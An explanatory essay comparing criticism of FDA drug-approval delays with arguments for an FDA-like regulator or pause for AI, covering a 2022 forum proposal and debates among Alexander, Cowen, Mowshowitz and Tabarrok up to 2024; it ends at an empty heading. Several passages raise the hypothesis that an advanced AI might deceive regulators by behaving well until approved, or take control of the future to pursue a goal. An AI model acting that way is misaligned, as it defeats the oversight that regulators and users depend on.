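# Opposing FDA delay for drugs while favouring it for AI: the dispute over selective precaution

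## The case against drug delay, and the first calls to copy it for AI (to early 2023)

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Many writers in and near the rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers and researchers long interested in the dangers of AI, argue that the agency causes deaths by holding back good drugs. Yet these writers would accept similar delay for AI that might wipe out humanity. Progress and libertarian writers answer that any AI regulator would have the same faults these critics find in the FDA. The dispute is about selective precaution, which means favouring heavy caution for one technology while opposing it for most others.

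### How the FDA approves a drug

Under the FDA's system of approval regulation, a company may not sell a new drug until the agency has reviewed tests of it and given permission. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs clearance to begin trials on people, which usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in a small group, phase 2 tests for early signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company files the results in a new drug application, and FDA reviewers decide whether to approve the drug.

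Before 1962, a manufacturer only had to submit evidence of safety and could start selling unless the FDA rejected the application within sixty days, according to Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (1977). Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked it in the United States because she thought the tests inadequate, though its American distributors had already given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which require "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The burden on companies grew quickly. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

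For decades the FDA's default was two pivotal trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial, backed by confirmatory evidence, would normally be enough, and called the old practice a "dogma". Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change.

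A regulator of this kind can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a beneficial one. Officials are much more likely to be blamed for the first error, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and newspapers can trace their injuries to the agency that approved it. Patients who die waiting for a good drug die of their disease, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with an unfinished review. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, places these patients in an "invisible graveyard".

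Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, thought Congress made the imbalance worse. He complained that hearings attacking the approval of a drug had been too frequent to count, while the agency could not find one in its whole history about a failure to approve. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, by contrast, saw the pressure coming mainly from industry. When a senator asked him whether industry and consumer groups pushed the agency equally hard, he said industry pushed a thousand times harder. Seidman records both complaints and observes that people who see the agency as under pressure can reach opposite conclusions about whether it approves too much or too little.

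### What delay costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the costs and benefits of the 1962 amendments. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been prescribing useless drugs because of inflated claims, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they found out. Yet demand four years after a launch differed little from demand at the start. Peltzman therefore estimated that the amendments saved only about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. Against this, Peltzman estimated losses of $300–400 million a year from a reduced flow of new drugs and information, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute equates the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

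FDA witnesses responded at Senate hearings that same year. They said the fall in new drugs had begun before 1962, and the number of truly important ones had held steady for 22 years. They also rejected the accounting, since nobody knew what dollar value to put on "a child born without arms or legs". The point about timing has force. Gieringer (1985) criticises the FDA in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, a paper in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, but accepts that new drugs declined in other countries too. Gieringer also accepts that part of the American decline, all of which Peltzman had blamed on regulation, may have been the industry's own response to public alarm over thalidomide.

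FDA witnesses had also insisted that Americans were not missing any valuable drug that had been adequately shown to be safe and effective. Seidman remarks that this is close to a tautology, since the FDA decides what counts as adequate. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, deeply suspicious of drug companies, had held the power to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted the witnesses' statements.

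Gieringer measured the harm of delay in lives instead of dollars. Using mortality tables and conversations with medical experts, Gieringer estimated that new drugs had cut annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. If a one-year delay pushes all such gains back by a year, it causes 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade. Gieringer admits that the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Drugs for high blood pressure were underused for years after approval until a public campaign got doctors and patients to use them, so earlier approval might have saved fewer people than the estimate implies. The estimate also excludes non-fatal illness and drugs that companies never brought to market.

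A more concrete case is timolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta blockers, which the FDA approved in November 1981 for preventing second heart attacks. A study published seven months earlier had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, so the review period alone accounts for roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Wardell pointed out that clinical evidence for beta blockers went back to 1974, and Gieringer, counting from that date, estimated 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. In the same paper, Gieringer estimated that approving thalidomide might have caused 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States.

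The larger beta-blocker number depends on hindsight. In 1974 nobody could be sure that the early results would hold up, and early results often do not. FDA's *22 Case Studies* describes drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase 2 but disappointed in phase 3, on effectiveness in 14 cases, on safety in one and on both in seven. BioPharma Dive noted that the agency released the report while several critics of its slowness were rumoured candidates to run the FDA under Donald Trump. Because the FDA picked the cases for their failure, they don't show how often promising drugs fail, but they do show why an estimate of the harm from delay should also count the bad drugs that a faster system would have let through. The early results for Covid-19 vaccines did hold up. *Peltzman Revisited*, by Casey Mulligan, found large net benefits from the accelerated approvals of 2020; even so,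 by the Becker Friedman Institute's account of the work, a half-year delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars.

### A threshold that minimises harm

All these estimates ask whether the FDA is too cautious overall. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, thought the question meaningless until someone names the disease. By convention, a trial's designers cap at 2.5% the chance that a drug with no effect will pass. The paper replaces the fixed cap with a rule: choose the size of the trial and the bar for approval that together minimise expected harm to patients. With even odds beforehand that the drug works, expected harm is

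½ (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ (N·c₂·β + n·γ·N·c₂)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial. Approving a useless drug with side effects does harm c₁ to each patient, and rejecting a drug that works does harm c₂. The chances of those two mistakes are α and β. The term n·c₁ is the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and γ is a small constant for the wait that each extra participant imposes on everyone else with the disease.

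For a trial of a given size, setting the derivative of this sum to zero puts the bar at

λ = d/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/d

where λ is the test score a drug must reach and d is the score an effective drug would get on average. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the logarithm is zero and the bar sits halfway between the expected score of a useless drug and that of a good one. As the disease gets worse, c₂ grows, the logarithm turns negative and the bar drops. If the side effects are worse than the disease, the bar rises.

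Montazerhodjat and Lo took the harms from a national study of the burden of disease. They scored severity from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Side effects got a score of 0.07 for every drug. Some of the results:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
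| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the full list and too loose for the other five. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. These figures depend on rough inputs, especially the single score for side effects and the assumption that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If far fewer work, the threshold should be stricter for every disease.

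The FDA has since moved part of the way. Its draft guidance of June 2026 ties the appropriate threshold to how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a result that misses the 2.5% threshold may be acceptable in some circumstances, while 2.5% may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work. The agency considers the seriousness of the disease separately, when it judges whether one trial is enough.

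### An "FDA for Artificial Intelligence"

The harm-minimising rule favours speed only when waiting would do more damage than a mistake. Some people who worried about AI believed that, in their case, mistakes would do more damage.

In 2022 a contributor to a rationalist discussion forum proposed lobbying for an FDA for AI. The contributor thought poorly of the FDA, and credited Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, with tracking its damage to drug development and health. The contributor agreed that regulation had a terrible record of making consumers, investors and workers better off, but wanted it for AI because it was good at stalling growth.

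The proposer suggested this out of despair about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. The proposer believed that alignment research had failed, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, was coming soon, and that humanity's chance of survival was therefore close to zero. A law might at least buy time, and the proposer guessed that in 5% or more of possible futures a sufficiently arbitrary and bloated bureaucracy would stop AGI indefinitely.

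The most original part of the proposal was its claim that bad drafting would help. Mistakes in regulation do harm in most industries because they mostly block useful activity. A careless clause in a drug law can keep insulin off the market, and an over-strict building code can leave poor people with nowhere to live. But this proposal was meant to block activity, so vague wording, favours to special interests and wide powers for courts would all help by slowing AI companies down. The proposer wanted the companies to spend time on forms about jobs and meetings about discrimination so that they had less time to build a superintelligence. Accepting bad drafting would also make the bill easy to pass, since its sponsors could give every faction whatever it asked for. Alexander made a milder version of this argument in 2023.

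The proposer responded to the worry that China would carry on developing AI by arguing that a few extra years would be worthwhile if the alternative was extinction, and that governments tend to copy each other's rules. One reader doubted that other governments would follow, since Europe's data protection law had not led the US government to adopt anything similar. Another pointed out that California had passed a law much like it.

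The proposal's sharpest critic started from the same view of the FDA but drew the opposite conclusion. The critic cited Alexander's blog for the claim that the agency's delays kill far more people than they save, and posts by another rationalist blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, for further examples and for the failures of Covid policy. The critic argued that regulators do this much damage with drugs and nuclear power, which they understand fairly well, so there was every reason to expect worse with AI, which they would understand much less. The critic also feared what a government might do if it controlled a superintelligence.

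A second, more specific strand of the objection was that a regulator that obstructs AI projects would also obstruct alignment research, which has to reach real systems at some point. Another participant suggested that a rich company such as DeepMind might pay for compliance and barely slow down, while a small safety group like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might become a regulated entity just by switching on a computer. An exemption for safety research might not help, because courts could read it narrowly.

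The first defender to reply accepted, for the sake of argument, that the FDA does net harm, but denied that this implied anything about AI regulation, because the consequences of having no regulator differ. Without the FDA, more patients would get treatments early; some would be harmed, but perhaps fewer would die overall. If AI had no regulator, companies would race ahead with no good safety plan, and everyone might die. A bad AI agency might delay a cure for cancer by ten years, which would be a real loss but far smaller than human extinction.

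The proposer then adopted the same argument and openly accepted that the new agency could do harm. It might prevent a start-up from curing Alzheimer's disease a decade before AGI arrived, condemning those patients to dementia. To explain why the agency was still worth having, the proposer imagined a world in which Pfizer was almost certainly on its way to a pill that would instantly wipe out humanity, and said that there the FDA "is your best friend".

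The pill is an extreme case of the harm-minimising rule. If c₁ grows without limit while c₂ stays fixed, the bar for approval rises until nothing passes. So a person can call the FDA too strict on pancreatic cancer and want a near-total block on AI without contradiction, as long as the estimates of harm are right. But the pill example assumes near-certain catastrophe, which many readers outside this circle would dispute.

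It also assumes that blocking the product solves the problem, as it does with a lethal pill. Delaying AGI by five years helps only if somebody uses the time, and if the rules slow alignment research as much as everything else, the danger at the end is the same. The defenders' answer to this was weak. One of them said that regulators usually go after products that reach consumers, and that safety research was far from that. This may well be true of a narrow law, but the proposal called for the vaguest and widest law its sponsors could get, which is the kind most likely to restrict safety researchers. Someone also raised regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the firms it regulates, and got the reply that a few protected giants might at least find it easier to agree on safety.

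Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, used the FDA to make a more modest point, that technological progress can be slowed. People often told her that nobody can stop it, and in late 2022 she answered with a list of technologies that societies had slowed or nearly halted, including nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. She wrote that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. In a later essay she asked whether people who think progress is unstoppable really believe that the FDA does not slow the drug industry. If they answered that the agency only holds drugs to the speed at which companies can develop them safely, she replied that the same limit would be enough for AI.

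The example is hard to dispute as proof that a state can slow a valuable technology, and it draws on the same record that the FDA's critics deplore. It is less clear whether AI is similar enough. One of her readers objected that no item on the list combines the three obstacles to slowing AI: a danger with no concrete instance to convince the uninitiated, massive economic costs from any effective ban, and a need for fast agreement between countries. Another reader thought the first of these circular, since it amounts to saying that the case for caution cannot win because it has not won yet. But the FDA's own history gives some support to the point about concrete instances, since Congress passed the 1962 amendments after the world had seen what thalidomide did to children.

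## 2023: Alexander, Cowen and Mowshowitz on whether AI is an exception

### Nuclear power and the size of the bet

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, noted that by February 2023 a hundred million people had signed up for the company's ChatGPT and that, as far as anyone knew, it had killed nobody. He was replying to people who wanted such systems shut down, and his main warning to them was the example of nuclear power. The activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure that they were saving the world, a certainty Aaronson called "as misplaced as it's possible to be". By adding procedural hurdles and driving up the cost of nuclear plants, they made countries burn more fossil fuel and so contributed to climate change.

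He did not claim to be certain. The verdict on the activists might flip again if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age, and for the same reason he would not endorse anybody's detailed story about the future of AI, hopeful or grim. He accepted that nothing else matters to someone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity. He himself might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. One reader replied that this did not justify continuing to develop AI, since nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%.

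Scott Alexander replied in March. He agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and added the example of housing, where reviews meant to prevent harm had made homes scarce and expensive. He thought technology in general was a great bet, but that a gambler with a great bet still has to decide how much to stake. To address this, he used the Kelly rule, a formula from gambling theory.

Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet again and again, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average result, about $5,770 after ten tosses. But all of that average comes from the 5.6% of gamblers who win every toss and finish with $102,400. The rest have nothing. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes the fraction f of current wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after the toss:

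0.75·ln(1 + f) + 0.25·ln(1 − f)

The best f is one half. With that stake, the median result is eight wins and two losses, which turns $100 into about $641, and no run of losses can reduce the money to zero.

Alexander considered any technology that could destroy the world to be a bet of everything humanity has. If ten ordinary technologies, like petrol or refrigerants, each have even odds of turning out well or badly, about five go wrong, and society absorbs the damage and keeps the benefits of the others. If ten technologies have the same odds but any failure would end the world, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

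Several readers objected that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that every doubling is worth the same to them. Someone who values each dollar equally should stake everything every time. Another reader defended the rule on grounds unrelated to utility, pointing out that over enough rounds a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than a rival who always stakes some other fraction. But the logarithm is also a problem for Alexander's argument. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict follower of the rule must refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, whatever the prize, and nobody lives like that. Without the rule, Alexander can still argue that nobody recovers from extinction, but how much this should count depends on how likely extinction is. One reader thought that opposing AI research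 made sense if the odds of a killer AI were even, but not if they were one in a million and nuclear war was a far greater danger.

Another reader used the Kelly rule to argue against Alexander. In this reader's view, AI research is many bets, such as ChatGPT and the chess program Stockfish, and a Kelly bettor raises the stakes as the small bets pay off. This is a good argument as long as people can survive each failure and learn from it. It fails if AI systems behave well up to some level of ability and then slip out of control, as many people worried about AI expect.

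The most awkward objection for anyone who favours selective precaution was that people who fought nuclear power probably gave it odds about as bad as those Alexander gives AI. To treat the two cases differently, Alexander has to show that the anti-nuclear campaigners were wrong for reasons they could have seen at the time, and that those reasons don't apply to AI. The Kelly rule can't help with this, because a gambler has to know the odds before using it.

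### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, doubted that anyone could supply such odds. His essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* came out on 27 March 2023, and The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical change in technology. He expected AI to bring such change soon, and he saw American dominance as under strain.

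Cowen compared AI with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also helped cause the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He argued that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this, and that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He concluded that people should adopt "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusted long arguments about doom, because he thought destruction was easier to picture than how a changed society would hold together, so people grew gloomier the longer they argued. He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

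Agnosticism alone is not a reason to go ahead, and Cowen himself asked who would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He still wrote that "we should take the plunge," because he thought the old stability would end whatever Americans did about AI. He argued that they might as well get something in return, such as cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If they waited, he expected them to get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

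Zvi Mowshowitz, whose posts the critic of the 2022 proposal had cited against regulators, went through the essay line by line in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*. He agreed with Cowen about almost every technology other than AI. He thought most of the inventions that societies had suppressed were good, and he complained that America now stopped people from building houses or trying new medicines without explicit permission. He also found the direct risks of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, fully acceptable.

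Mowshowitz made an exception for AI above some threshold of ability. He argued that if somebody builds a system that is more intelligent than people, thinks faster and can copy itself, somebody will give it an ambitious goal, since programmers were already turning GPT into an agent that acts by itself. Taking control of the future is the surest way to achieve most goals, and a system that can do this will do it. He thought doubts about particular scenarios did not weaken this conclusion, because it held whichever scenario came about. He also thought real agnosticism about the outcome would make the outlook worse, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value.

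That last step is weaker than it looks, because companies train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones that behave usefully, rather than drawing them at random from all possible systems. Whether this is enough is the problem of alignment, and Mowshowitz's own readers disagreed with him about it. One thought developers could keep a system's aims in check by controlling its training data, and put the chance of doom between 0.1% and 10%. Mowshowitz expected safety methods that worked on current systems to fail suddenly, at the worst possible time.

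He also answered the argument about China. He allowed that if an American AGI carried a 50% risk of killing everyone and a Chinese one 75%, figures he made up for illustration, perhaps America should go first. But he argued that people who believed this should say so "with heavy hearts", and should not treat the 50% as undefined and therefore close to zero. He also thought that declaring the race unavoidable would make it faster and less safe.

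### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander was blunter in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution), where he accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody can predict anything about AI, it will be fine. He estimated the existential risk at 33%. He then looked for a stronger argument that Cowen might have meant, and tested each one by applying it to an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

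Cowen might have meant that the estimate should start low because hardly anything ever threatens to kill off humanity. But nobody has a base rate for giant starships, and for AI people can choose one to suit themselves, a game rationalists call "reference class tennis". None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Yet by Alexander's count, a species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

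Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is just one of a hundred possibilities, and so has about a 1% chance. The aliens could be scientists or missionaries, or they could be long dead. But listing more harmless possibilities doesn't make the ship safer, because there is no reason to think they are all equally likely. Alexander also rejected the idea that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anybody had studied the question.

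Alexander's own rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty has the same fault as counting scenarios. Somebody who knew nothing about the starship could give a 50% chance each to "the aliens kill everyone", "the aliens trade with us" and "the aliens ignore us", and these can't all be right. He did not use this rule to reach 33%. He said that figure came from long thought, but he did not show how.

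The accusation of a fallacy fits Cowen's remark that extinction is a "distant possibility", which treats ignorance of the risk as a reason to think it is low. The accusation does not apply to the other half of his essay. There, Cowen argued for going ahead because stability would end anyway and China would not wait, and a person could accept both claims while putting the risk at 33%. Mowshowitz argued against these claims, but Alexander did not address them.

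Cowen had also written that America had "designed/tolerated" a decentralised society so that it could take the plunge. Alexander called this nonsense. He joked that America had designed its society "for excellence at strangling innovation" and had at last met a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators and people who hate everything new could solve. The 2022 forum proposal was a serious version of much the same argument.

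Cowen replied quickly; *AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, links to his reply. In *Open Thread 270*, Alexander said that he had responded in turn and that they partly disagreed about whether he had misunderstood the original essay. Mowshowitz covered the exchange in his news round-up *AI #6*, under the heading "Cowen versus Alexander Continued", and called it "a failure to communicate".

In May Cowen made his case on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, posted the programme's summary of his position, which was that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. On the programme he also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the risk, and one listener took this up in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical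 model for AI X-Risk*. Cowen said that nobody had built one in some twenty years of serious discussion. A critic replied by naming models by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, but those forecast when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, not the probability of extinction. It is hard to see what model could satisfy Cowen if he still believed that nobody can foresee such futures.

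In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner rejected both a shutdown and Cowen's call to take the plunge. He wanted an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. This at least offered an answer to who would use the time gained by a delay, a question the forum's defenders had handled badly in 2022.

### A single dial for progress

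In June Mowshowitz tried to explain why people he admired were, in his view, arguing so poorly. Cowen had just criticised a statement by AI researchers and executives about the risk of extinction, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published an essay playing down a wide range of AI dangers. Mowshowitz guessed that both men thought politics offered a single dial for progress, which set how much people could do without permission in housing, energy, medicine and AI alike.

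The ideal would be to set the dial high, with a narrow exception for AI that might cause extinction. But if exceptions aren't politically workable, every warning about AI turns the dial down for everything. The new AI rules would favour established companies and restrict everyday uses without guarding against extinction. Someone who believed this would support progress of every kind and worry less about whether each argument was sound.

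Mowshowitz had some evidence for this theory about motives from Cowen's own words. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson had argued for letting small groups catch Covid on purpose, under isolation. Cowen treated this as equivalent in practice to the Netherlands' light lockdown, because "it all gets filtered through public choice". Public choice is the economic study of how officials and voters respond to their own incentives, and Cowen thought only very blunt messages could survive that filtering.

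Mowshowitz thought the theory partly true. Covid policy did become more sensible about masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings, because some people kept insisting on the details. One reader was more critical, calling the dial a story people tell themselves to feel clever about shouting slogans. American law does have more than one setting, since a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug but can sell most software without anyone's permission.

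If Mowshowitz had only a single dial for progress in AI and everything else, he would still "crank that sucker as high as it can go" on any practical margin, even though he knew this might get everyone killed. He believed that a prosperous society, in which people had time to think and something to hope for, would make much better decisions about AI. He wanted an exception for AI, but he would not accept more caution about everything else to get it.

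Mowshowitz proposed several trades to the other side. Both camps could drop the rhetoric and investigate how real the single dial was. The worriers could put more effort into persuading AI companies and officials, where nuance was possible, in return for private support. They could ask less for a slowdown and more for investment in solutions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested spending as much on making AI safe as on making it capable. The worriers could also campaign harder for new housing, energy and medical progress, while the champions of progress turned their attention to those fields and stopped dismissing extinction in public. Mowshowitz was already doing much of what he offered on housing and medicine. Cowen and Andreessen would have had to give up more, since by Mowshowitz's account they saw AI as the last good hope for progress.

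### Regulation that "fails in a predictable direction"

In September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on whether to pause AI, meaning to halt or slow development of the most capable systems. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. Alexander reviewed their arguments in October.

One option was a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, lasting no longer than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. Another was a pause to build a regulator. David Manheim suggested an FDA-like agency that would fast-track small systems and new uses of old ones, but test the most advanced ones for dangerous abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves.

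Alexander knew that many people in technology distrust regulators, and he gave the supporters' reply that regulation "fails in a predictable direction". It usually prevents bad things, but it prevents good things too. He wrote that America had had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, because the commission had stopped anyone from building a plant until 2023. The FDA keeps medicines safe and fairly effective, but people die because of its delays, as its critics point out. San Francisco hardly ever approves new housing, which prevents bad houses from spoiling people's views but leaves thousands of people homeless. If AI regulators behaved the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop, but the systems would be safe.

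He overstated the nuclear example. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of American reactors that already had construction permits opened after 1975. But the approval and completion of new projects nearly stopped. Three examples also can't establish a general rule. Ralph Nader complained that industry pushed the FDA far harder than consumers did, and that pressure would make a regulator too lenient.

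Alexander himself gave two reasons why the pattern might not hold for AI. A superintelligent system might deceive its regulators by behaving well until they approved it. Or it might be so powerful that it could endanger humanity from inside a sealed test environment, before it was approved. Drug reviewers face neither problem, because a drug can't notice that it is in a trial and a bad one harms only the people who take it. Alexander wrote that anyone who expects AI to behave like this might prefer a total stop, but he doubted that governments could enforce one for more than a few decades, because people would eventually be able to train such systems on a laptop.

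Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that under one, safety researchers would need government approval for their experiments, which would slow them "just as the FDA slows down medical research". If she is right, even a reliably cautious regulator could leave the world no better prepared when the pause ends. Alexander thought much depended on whether alignment researchers needed more advanced models to work on. The few he had asked said they still had plenty to do with GPT-4.

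Alexander now put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, down from 33% in March. But he thought it more than 50% likely that, without AI, humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He thought engineered diseases were the most likely cause, and economic stagnation, rising totalitarianism and falling birth rates the main alternatives. One commenter checked the articles Alexander had linked to as evidence of decline and found that several did not support his claims. In one of them, Alexander himself had argued that falling birth rates were less threatening than some people believed.

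Even if both figures are accepted, they do not favour rushing ahead, because the choice is rarely between AI now and no AI ever. If the 50% were spread evenly over the century, waiting five years would carry a risk of about 3.4%. A five-year pause would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 17%, assuming that safe AI would remove the other dangers. Alexander expected those dangers to take generations to reach a crisis, which makes a short wait even less risky. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the pause for lack of medical advances, a loss that Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, tried to calculate in 2024.

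Barnett warned in the debate that a pause might not stay short, because temporary bans tend to become permanent. But he thought an indefinite ban on AI would probably require a global police state. Alexander was less sure, writing that people a hundred years ago would have said the same about a ban on building houses, and that California had more or less imposed one.

He concluded that he would consider a regulatory or surgical pause. It should be strong if other countries joined, and otherwise weak enough that hostile countries could not catch up. He did not entirely trust the government to handle a pause correctly, but wanted to see its proposal before rejecting it.

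## 2024: Whether governments would regulate the right risk, and what delay would cost

Alexander was ready to consider a government pause partly because he expected regulators to err towards caution. Six months later, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments would regulate the wrong risk. He accepted that AI companies might be putting the world at risk, but thought a bigger role for the state was justified only if someone could also show that it would improve matters.

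### What governments would regulate

Tabarrok distinguished misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system acts on its own against human interests. He expected governments to regulate misuse of AI as they regulate other technologies, with a few reasonable rules and many costly ones. He blamed this partly on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by failing to act, which makes delay the safer choice for officials. He also blamed the power of small, well-organised groups to win protection at everyone else's expense.

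His evidence included a May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at which senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

Tabarrok expected governments to do almost nothing useful about misalignment, because politicians answer to voters in one country at the next election, while most of the harm from extinction would fall on other countries and later generations. He pointed out that governments already run up debts for their successors to pay and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels. They also want AI for their armies. States regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, yet they still raced to build nuclear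 weapons. Tabarrok thought AI regulation would similarly slow progress overall while giving a relative boost to weapons, propaganda and police surveillance.

He did not think skilful campaigning would solve this. In the 1970s environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. According to Tabarrok, the act now exempts oil, gas and highways but holds up solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail.

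On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called tlevin replied to Tabarrok that this showed only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that campaigning for particular AI rules does harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would have to explain why the environmental act was a better guide than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that the environmentalists had got the specific law they wanted, and that stirring up fear of AI builds support for foolish rules as well as good ones.

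His claim about misalignment was already doubtful. Another reader, David Mathers, noted that the US commerce secretary had just chosen Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, said it was studying both misuse and misalignment, though he called this "contingent and precious". These examples show that officials can take an interest in misalignment, but not that they would hold up a profitable or militarily useful system because of it.

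### The charge of inconsistency

Tabarrok did not mention the FDA in the essay, but he had written elsewhere that he wanted to limit the agency's mandatory powers to labelling and make its tests of effectiveness "completely non-binding". He said he could also have argued against its safety testing, but had not. Since he distrusted regulators in both fields, he could fairly ask why people who shared his view of the FDA wanted a regulator for AI.

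The charge is strongest when it uses the FDA critics' own public-choice theory, that officials respond to blame over visible victims. If this is also true of officials at an AI agency, they would respond to harms such as a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice, because the parents could testify to Congress, or an illustrator losing work to AI, because the illustrator has a union, but human extinction would leave nobody to blame them. They would therefore be strict with useful everyday AI and lax about the danger that led people to want an agency. The largest companies would also have a strong incentive to capture the agency and turn its rules against smaller rivals.

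Anyone who accepts this theory for drugs must explain why it fails for AI. Arguing that AI is more dangerous isn't enough, because greater danger makes a good regulator more valuable but not more likely.

One partial answer is that officials would die too, so they have a personal stake in preventing extinction that drug reviewers don't have in most of the drugs they review. Seth Herd, replying to Tabarrok, argued that few people in government understood the case for extinction risk, and that those who came to understand it might change their minds for the sake of their children and grandchildren. Smaller AI disasters could also produce visible victims, as thalidomide did, and lead people to blame regulators before a fatal disaster, unless the first serious failure is the fatal one.

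### Targeted rules and farmers' fields

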